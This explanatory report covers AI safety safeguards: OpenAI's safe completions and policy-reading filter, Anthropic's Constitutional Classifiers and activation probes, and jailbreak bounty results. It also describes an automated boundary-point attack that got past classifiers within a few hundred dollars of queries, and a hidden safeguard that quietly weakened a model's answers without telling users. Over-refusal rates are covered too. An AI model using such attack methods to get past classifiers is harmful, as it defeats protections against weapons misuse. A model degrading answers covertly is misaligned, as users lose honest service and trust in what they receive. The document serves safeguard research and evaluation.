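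Refusal training teaches a model to answer a request in full or not at all, depending on what the user seems to intend. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. o3 fully answered the one that sounded more innocent and refused the other, although a full answer to either would have been equally dangerous.

In August 2025 OpenAI described its replacement, safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. The model learns to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general information without operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to answer, it refuses, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

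Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

r = h · s.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness (h) and 0.2 for safety (s), an overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare apology scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. The scores depend only on the prompt and the final reply, so this stage doesn't directly reward or penalise the model for quoting the policy in its hidden reasoning.

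OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. Intent still counts to some extent, because the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the user asks for general information.

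To compare the two kinds of training, the researchers built two models that differed only in which kind they received. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful ends, and made little difference to safety on other prompts. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

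Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

Safe completions also seem to make the remaining mistakes less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think those failures were probably mild.

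### What a partial answer reveals

None of these tests measured how much an outsider could learn about the policy. In principle, a partial answer can reveal more than a refusal. If a model can refuse, answer partly or answer fully, and each is equally likely, its response carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for two equally likely options. The level of detail at which the answer stops carries more information. Suppose answers on a subject can have eight levels of detail and the permitted limit is equally likely to be any of them. An outsider needs three well-chosen requests to find the limit from yes-or-no responses, but only one if the model always answers right up to the limit.

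Real replies are harder to interpret. As with DeepSeek R1's slanted answers, a gap in a reply may come from a rule or from missing knowledge, and the reply may not show which.

GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question listed the kinds of figures it was withholding, explained why, and suggested that the user consult published standards and manufacturers. OpenAI's reward encourages such explanations by counting clear, well-reasoned refusals as helpful. The user learns much more about the rule from this reply than from o3's one-sentence apology, but still doesn't learn the exact threshold. The explanation may also be wrong, as Gemma's was when it refused to discuss yoga.

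Safe completions therefore blur the line between answered and refused requests, but they can make the line between permitted and forbidden content easier to see. Companies can also improve refusals without changing which requests their models refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### A filter that reads its policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open-weight model in two sizes. A developer gives it a written policy and a text, and it reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before returning a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed.

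Developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard keep their policies on their own servers, so the model's files don't contain a policy the way the files of Stable Diffusion's filter do. Someone who downloads the model can study how it interprets policies but can't find out which policy a particular company uses.

If a company's policy leaks, an outsider can give the text to their own copy of gpt-oss-safeguard and closely reproduce the company's filter, including its mistakes, without sending the company any requests. Readers of Claude's constitution can't do this, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. A company can reduce the risk from a leak by training its own private version of the filter.

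| | Specification trained into the model | Policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full text | OpenAI | The developer who wrote it |
| What the public weights contain | Nothing, since OpenAI keeps these models private | The filter's way of reading policies, but no developer's policy |
| Where the rules could surface | Hidden reasoning, summaries, refusals | The filter's reasoning, if users see it |
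| How the company changes them | Usually by further training | By editing the text |

The filter's reasoning could disclose more of the policy's text than o3's did, because the filter receives the policy as input and can copy a clause word for word, whereas o3 had to reproduce one learned in training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), developers get the filter's full chain of thought. If they showed it to users, it might satisfy people who want to know why the filter blocked them, but every block would then reveal part of the policy and an example of how the filter applies it.

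Even someone with the full text of the rules couldn't predict every verdict. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on OpenAI's test of accuracy when applying several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that its filter can be slow and expensive to run.

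### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

A filter can cite a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that reason before they decide. These filters sometimes identified a harm in their reasoning but gave a verdict of "safe", or found the text acceptable but flagged it anyway. The study didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so how often that filter does this is unknown.

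They measure consistency with two scores. S_pg rates how well the reasoning applies the policy, and S_de rates how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. The overall score is

S = λS_pg + (1 − λ)S_de,

where λ sets the relative weight of the two. Filters were less accurate on the groups of texts where this score was lower.

Wang and colleagues then trained filters to be more consistent. Another model wrote explanations for verdicts known to be correct, and the filter learned from the explanations that scored well. A further step strengthened the link between the parts of the network that produce the reasoning and those that produce the verdict. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average F1 score on five collections of prompts rose from 70% to 82%, and consistency rose from 8.0 to 9.4. GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning filter, had already reached an F1 score of 81%, so the improvement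 over it was small.

Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better verdicts. A different training method gave the highest consistency score, 9.65, but a slightly lower F1 score. The training explanations also came from a model that already had the right answer, so the filters may have partly learned to justify verdicts. So an outsider who obtained such a filter's reasoning would have better evidence of the policy's wording than of its decision boundary.

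### Layers around a model

OpenAI uses both trained-in rules and separate filters to limit biological risk. Its *GPT-5 System Card* classed GPT-5 Thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which the main worry is a novice seeking help with a known pathogen. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail about the defences in place a year later.

Astra itself has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also scans every conversation and passes any that concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower "safety reasoner", similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner decides where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds probes, which read the model's internal activations. When a probe detects a possible danger, the system pauses the reply while another check decides whether to continue.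 OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly raise concerns and can restrict or ban them.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model misses 3% of attacks and the classifiers miss 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.3% of attacks get past both. If the classifiers miss every attack the model misses, 3% get past both.

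The monitors also block some dual-use laboratory help that the model would give, so the system has more than one boundary between allowed and refused requests. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary too, which the company can switch on for accounts that seem risky. Two users may therefore get different decisions on the same request, and an outsider who pools results from several accounts may be mixing two policies.

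In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra without the monitors replied safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97% of dual-use ones, and it refused 2.2% of harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on its own prompts. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7% of the harmless ones. Part of the difference may reflect disagreement about which requests should be refused.

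OpenAI's jailbreak tests offer some evidence on whether leaks help attackers. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to find. They found new cybersecurity jailbreaks, which the company then addressed. Testers from four outside firms could see which stage had blocked a request, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI reports no test comparing otherwise equal groups with and without the extra information, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

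With the next model, one layer of safeguards could hide a fault in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again covers safeguards for biology and chemistry, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists real-time safeguards among its sections. In the tests described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers could turn some of these safeguards off. Without the biological classifiers, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and went on helping, but SecureBio warned that this help could still be useful for harmful purposes.

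Every variant with full safeguards refused all of these requests throughout, because the separate filters blocked them. Customers could not have known that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. Those refusals matter because OpenAI may switch off classifiers for trusted users and because attackers can get past them, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5's input classifier.

### How quickly a leaked policy can change

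SecureBio sent OpenAI its early findings on October 30, 2026. On November 6, SecureBio received updated versions, including one that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers. A company can therefore change a model's refusals within about a week. SecureBio says the variants it tested shared the same underlying checkpoint, so OpenAI may have changed the model's instructions or settings instead of retraining it. OpenAI can also switch on GPT-6 Astra's stricter boundary without new training, but only because it trained that boundary into the model beforehand.

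A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy and apply the new version to the next request. Maginative estimates that such changes take hours instead of weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* attributes the speed to supplying the policy when the filter runs instead of during training. The developer should still test the new wording, because a small edit can change verdicts on requests it wasn't meant to affect. Other filters take longer to change. For example, OpenAI has to train and tune its probes separately for each model.

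The value of a quick change depends on what leaked. If the leaked text shows that the company left out a subject, as Stable Diffusion's developers left out violence, the company can add a rule the same day. It can also move a threshold that people have started to exploit. But it can't drop a ban on weapons advice just because the ban leaked, so most of the policy has to stay the same. The leaked text would still be a mostly accurate account of what the company forbids.

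## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic has published an example of the rules behind one set of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, and has offered money to people who could get past the filters. They stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in their name is a list of allowed and forbidden subjects, and is separate from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude's values.

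### From a list of subjects to a filter

The list for chemical weapons appears in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its short forbidden part covers acquiring, making, formulating and delivering the most dangerous agents, and evading the controls on them. The allowed part has about a hundred entries, such as high-school chemistry and the colours of fireworks.

Some allowed entries reuse words from the forbidden part in a harmless setting, such as "developing release systems for a computer program". These should train the filter not to block a request just because it contains a certain word. A filter that made this mistake would block the purchasing clerk who wanted glass tubes.

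The allowed part of the list also includes crimes, such as making counterfeit money, because this filter covers only chemical weapons and leaves other crimes to Claude's own refusals. Anyone who has read the list can therefore tell that a refusal about counterfeit money didn't come from this filter.

To turn the list into training data, the researchers use a version of Claude that will help with anything. It writes requests on the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless replies. Language models translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless texts from contractors. They then train one language model to judge requests and another to judge replies. To cover a new subject, Anthropic edits the list, generates new data, and retrains the filters, a last step that developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard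 don't need.

The output filter has to judge a reply before the reply is complete. After each token it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the estimate after token k is

p_k = (1 − ω) · σ(z_k) + ω · max σ(z_j), with the maximum taken over all tokens j up to k.

Here z is the filter's raw score, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, so the filter first learns from every token and later from the highest estimate so far. In use, the highest estimate determines whether the reply is stopped. If the estimates run 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply stops at the second token, and the low third value doesn't reverse that.

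Stopping a reply partway leaves a fragment on the screen, as it did with DeepSeek. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 attempted jailbreaks and found that the fragment already contained harmful information in 1.17% of cases.

### A prototype that refused too much

For the first large test, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning that each sent at least 15 requests and was blocked at least three times. The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. A universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions, would have earned up to $15,000.

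Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports more than 3,000 hours of effort over two months. That figure is close to the low end of the researchers' 90% interval, which runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The researchers counted an answer if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted Claude gave. By that standard, nine of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to more than six questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unrestricted answer, no report contained more than five.

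They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified model, they give a novice a 95% chance of completing a step with a detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. With an unguarded system, the chance of completing 50 steps in a row is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%. The prototype's most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is

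0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and 0.77⁵⁰ is about 2 in a million. A real novice could ask again after a failed step, so the true reduction would be smaller.

Anthropic had told the participants how the defences were arranged and, between attempts, which of their answers had passed. No one found a universal jailbreak despite knowing the layout, though there was no comparison group without that knowledge. One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 tokens after the filter had decided to block.

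The prototype was strong against attacks, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses this often is unusable, and it also reveals more. By the formula from the first section, each of its replies can carry up to H(0.44) ≈ 0.99 bits, while a system that refuses 0.05% of requests gives its ordinary users at most 0.006 bits per reply.

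### Claude alone and Claude with filters

Sharma and colleagues also compared the model's own refusals with the filters, using a random tenth of the requests from the reward programme:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained-in refusals | about 14% |
| Trained-in refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained-in refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

The figure in the first row is low because many participants had softened their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. Even so, trained-in refusals stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on an unrestricted Claude, while the two filters together stopped nearly all of the rest.

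The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller filters and a longer list of allowed subjects, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added.

These tests probably make trained-in refusals look weaker than they are in ordinary use. The attempts drew heavily on published jailbreaks, which became known because they beat trained-in refusals. The researchers also discarded any attempt that failed on an unrestricted Claude. The set included attacks designed to get past filters, and a large subset used methods the filters hadn't seen in training. The filters therefore do have an advantage against known kinds of attack, but an 86% success rate on this set doesn't mean Claude would answer 86% of plain harmful requests.

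Sharma and colleagues chose filters because, in their early experiments, training a model to refuse attacks that had worked on it didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

The filters raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The figure is specific to chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. People who asked about chemistry also got more false alarms than other users.

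Running the filters increased computation by 23.7%. Almost all of the increase came from processing prompts, which averaged about 19,000 tokens in a sample of Claude.ai traffic, compared with about 600 for replies. Claude had already processed the same prompts to answer them, so a filter that could reuse that work would need far less computation.

### Seven days in public

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions and lasted a week, and nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 people who got past at least one question. They spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

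Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrained the filters.

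The grader, itself a Claude model, made attacks harder by refusing to grade about 1% of submissions. Most participants ran it again, and Anthropic estimates that the errors affected 0.26% of submissions.

### Reading the request and the reply together

Later tests found more weaknesses in the first generation of filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced many of them to the use of separate filters for requests and replies. Because neither filter checked both, they could miss an exchange whose meaning was clear only when the request and reply were read together.

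Attacks that got past the filters often made the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 under two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. An attacker who gets an answer this way may therefore get a wrong one. But the difference between the two attacks also suggests that others might reduce accuracy less.

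The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then reads the growing reply together with it. It used the same model as the older input filter, without special training, but running it on replies as well increased the compute the filters needed by half. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller filter in front, which screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. The first filter can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because it only escalates.

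The final version replaced the lightweight filter with a probe. In each round, people tried to find one method that would get the system to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts the methods that got it to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, older filters = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
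|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 requests | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both external filters | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and credible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

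The evidence that each version is harder to break is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage one, 198,000 requests would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even if it were no better than the oldest design, that chance would be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

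However, a universal jailbreak may exist even if nobody in such a programme finds one. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The 0.05% counts every request the system would have refused in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false alarms would be lower than 0.05%.

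### A filter inside the model

The probe takes the vectors that Claude computes anyway while it reads a prompt and writes a reply. At each token t it joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and calculates

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b),

where W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

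Training a probe raises a problem, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with ten harmless sentences, and a probe that learned from every token equally would learn to suspect those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and then weight each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ),

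where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is set to 1. If three positions have scores of −2, −2 and 3, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe then learns almost entirely from the place where it sees harm, and it can treat the opening as harmless at little cost.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did better than the smaller of two external filters and almost as well as the larger one. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger filter worked better than combining the two filters, because the probe's scores agreed less closely with theirs. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights did nearly as well.

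In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. An external filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the escalated exchanges, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_filter.

If the probe gives 2 and the filter gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the filter can cancel a mildly suspicious score from the probe. Fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges end in a refusal. But if the probe scores a harmful exchange as safe, the filter can't correct the mistake, because the exchange never reaches it.

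A probe that reads Claude's internal vectors is hard to classify as either a separate filter or part of the model. Like a typical filter, it has its own weights and blocks a reply instead of writing a refusal, and Anthropic can replace it without retraining Claude. But its only input is Claude's internal vectors, so it can't run on its own, and a probe trained on one model generally won't work on the next.

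Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also used this formula for their surrogates of Llama 2. Those surrogates predicted the model's own refusals, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to predict labels derived from the filters' constitution. The probe therefore applies Anthropic's written rules to Claude's internal representation of the text, whether or not Claude would have refused.

That difference could explain why a probe catches attacks that get past Claude's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so an attack might suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm. Similarly, Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output more easily than its internal representations. The 7,000 exchanges are weak evidence for this, because their writers weren't attacking a probe. The 1,736 hours of testing on the complete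 system are better evidence, though they don't separate the probe's contribution from the external filter's.

The probe gives outsiders little new to observe. In 2025, Anthropic told developers only that a classifier had stopped a reply. For its newer models, it usually names the policy area too, which shows what subject triggered the block but not whether a probe or an external filter detected it.

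Outsiders could learn much more if Anthropic released Claude's weights and kept the probe private. They could generate examples from the published list for chemical weapons, train their own probe on the same vectors, and probably come close to the original. With an external filter, they would have to guess which model it was built from. Keeping a probe secret therefore depends on keeping the model secret.

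### What a few hundred dollars bought

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reports that an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using about $330 and 660,000 queries, and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 using about $210 and 800,000 queries. The attack received only "blocked" or "not blocked" for each query, without scores or reasons.

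So each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less. The total cost was much higher because the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop attackers who have less skill, less time and fewer queries.

The institute also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban long before the attack succeeded. Both companies have since added defences against this method. The institute identifies Anthropic's system as the one that had withstood 3,700 hours of human attacks. This suggests that it tested the version from the 2025 challenge, so the result may not apply to the version with a probe.

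Like Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers, the institute needed only yes/no replies. Anthropic would reveal less of its policy if it stopped naming the policy area, but that wouldn't stop an attack that works without the name. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic now does in biology, might do more to prevent such attacks.

An attacker has to get past both the classifier and the answering model. For the model, the institute used a basic jailbreak found by a person, and it says in a footnote that such jailbreaks "are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifier systems". This is the most useful evidence for comparing the classifiers with trained-in refusals, but it is the judgement of experienced testers and not a measurement, because the institute gives no hours or success rates for jailbreaking the model. The judgement is consistent with the 2025 results, in which Claude's own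 refusals stopped few of the attacks and the filters stopped most of the rest.

### Watching accounts instead of requests

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks and recommends batch-level monitoring. Monitoring across requests can detect the repetition in a series of 600,000 attempts, which a filter can't do if it checks each request separately.

Low refusal rates make such monitoring much easier. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests will be blocked 0.5 times on average. If blocks fell at random, only about 1 in 6,000 such users would be blocked at least five times. An attacker whose requests are blocked half the time would reach five blocks after about ten requests. If the company closed each account after five blocks, an attack with 660,000 queries would use up about 66,000 accounts.

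Such a rule would have been useless with the 2025 prototype. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary requests, so honest users would have reached five blocks about as quickly as attackers.

Real blocks don't occur at random. A biologist may run into five in an afternoon, so a company should review an account's requests before closing it. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, so the monitor has to compare texts across accounts as well as count blocks on each one.

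Monitoring limits how many replies anyone can collect, but it doesn't change how much a single reply reveals. It works equally well when the answering model itself refuses, rather than a separate filter, as long as the company records the refusals.

### A limit on weak filters

The filters in the 2025 prototype were built from the same model they guarded, but Anthropic's later external filters are smaller than the models they guard, which keeps costs down. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make a filter ineffective.

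Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. Take any varied source of innocent prompts. There is then a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that for every filter that runs much faster than the model,

Pr(filter blocks a harmful prompt) ≈ Pr(filter blocks an innocent prompt).

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts would thus catch only about 0.05% of these harmful ones, and could catch more only by blocking more innocent prompts. The proof assumes that cryptographers can make puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set time, a common but unproved assumption in the field. It also assumes that the filter can't see the model's weights when it runs.

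The theorem establishes that such a model exists, and the model in the proof was built for that purpose. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to appear in practice. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. In the later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they add that an outside party's filter ought to work for any model, so a single counterexample is enough.

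That reply is sound if somebody promises a filter that is safe for every model. It is weaker against Anthropic, which needs filters for particular models it has trained. The theorem does not estimate how often a real model can be attacked in this way, so the 4.4% and 1 in 198,000 figures are still the better guide to how often such attacks succeed.

The main theorem doesn't apply to the exchange classifier, because that classifier also reads the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the reply, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns replies whose harm nobody can recognise from the text, such as a business plan that causes harm only when someone carries it out. Instructions for making a nerve agent are usually recognisable as harmful, so the second theorem matters less for the weapons that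 Anthropic's filters cover than for subtler kinds of harm.

Ball and colleagues conclude from both results that filtering needs about as much computing power as the model itself, along with access to the model's internals. If the filter were a second model with that much computing power, someone would have to make sure that it was safe too.

A probe seems to meet both demands. It adds very little computation, but it reads internal vectors that took the model's full computing power to produce. If Claude has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, the probe can use the result. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out probes.

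It doesn't show that the probes work, either. Such a probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can detect harm only if the model represents it in much the same way as the examples the probe was trained on. A model might represent an unusual request differently, and nobody has proved that Claude doesn't. The evidence for probes comes from tests, in which testers have so far found one serious jailbreak and no universal one.

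Only someone with the model's weights can run a probe. A business that uses Claude through Anthropic's service can put its own filter in front of it, but that filter has the handicap the theorem describes. Ball and colleagues infer that government auditors should have access to the weights of the models they check. More people could then learn where those models' boundaries are, so the access would need strict controls.

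NIST, the US standards agency, has published a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every attacker who keeps adapting. The proof probably applies to probes too. NIST recommends that companies continually monitor and update their defences, and Anthropic's design makes updating fairly easy. A probe for the 46-layer model in the example above has fewer than 190,000 weights, and Anthropic can retrain it from a revised list of subjects without changing how Claude answers anything else.

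## Claude Fable 5: hidden and visible safeguards

When a Constitutional Classifier stops a reply, the user can see that a safeguard has acted. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had several safeguards of this kind and one meant to go unnoticed. Within two days of protest, Anthropic made that one visible too. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one, and so blocks more harmless requests.

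### One set of weights, two models

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, starting with some that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model the company has tested. Fable 5 is fit for general release only because of its safeguards.

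Separate filters check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. When a filter flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal labeled with a category, unless they have asked for the same fallback. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the filters affected under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

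Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, gives an idea of how much the filters lower performance. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its attempts switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those attempts explain the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they lost about 18 points each on average. That is more than three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so the filters may act most often on tasks where the stronger model helps most, or switching models partway through may itself lower the score. A count of refusals would miss this loss, because Opus 4.8 still answers.

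### The fourth category

The launch announcement listed only those three subjects, but the 319-page system card included a fourth. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Anthropic wanted to limit Claude's help with building frontier AI, such as work on the systems that train large language models or on the design of AI chips. It worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

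Requests flagged for this reason stayed with Fable 5, which answered them less well and gave no notice. The passage named three methods as examples.

Anthropic could change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. It could also add a steering vector to the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues did to make Gemma refuse to discuss yoga. Or it could load a small set of extra weights. In a common version, a large table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A server can switch these extra weights on for one request and off for the next.

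This safeguard is hard to classify as either a separate filter or a trained-in refusal. Like a filter, it had to detect a forbidden subject, but the user then received a weakened answer from the model itself, much like DeepSeek R1's slanted answers.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could be considerable. If they received nearly all of the weakened answers, about 3% of their answers would be weaker if they sent 1% of all traffic, and about 30% if they sent 0.1%.

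Anthropic had therefore published the rule and the safeguard's rough layout. It did not disclose the decision boundary or, most importantly, whether the safeguard had acted on any particular answer. Outsiders learned of the safeguard from the system card, and it would have been much harder to discover by sending requests.

### Detecting a weakened answer

Suppose a developer gives Fable 5 tasks that can be marked right or wrong, and the hidden safeguard lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. If the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the safeguard is on or off, one marked answer supplies

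H(0.7) − ½[H(0.8) + H(0.6)] ≈ 0.035 bits

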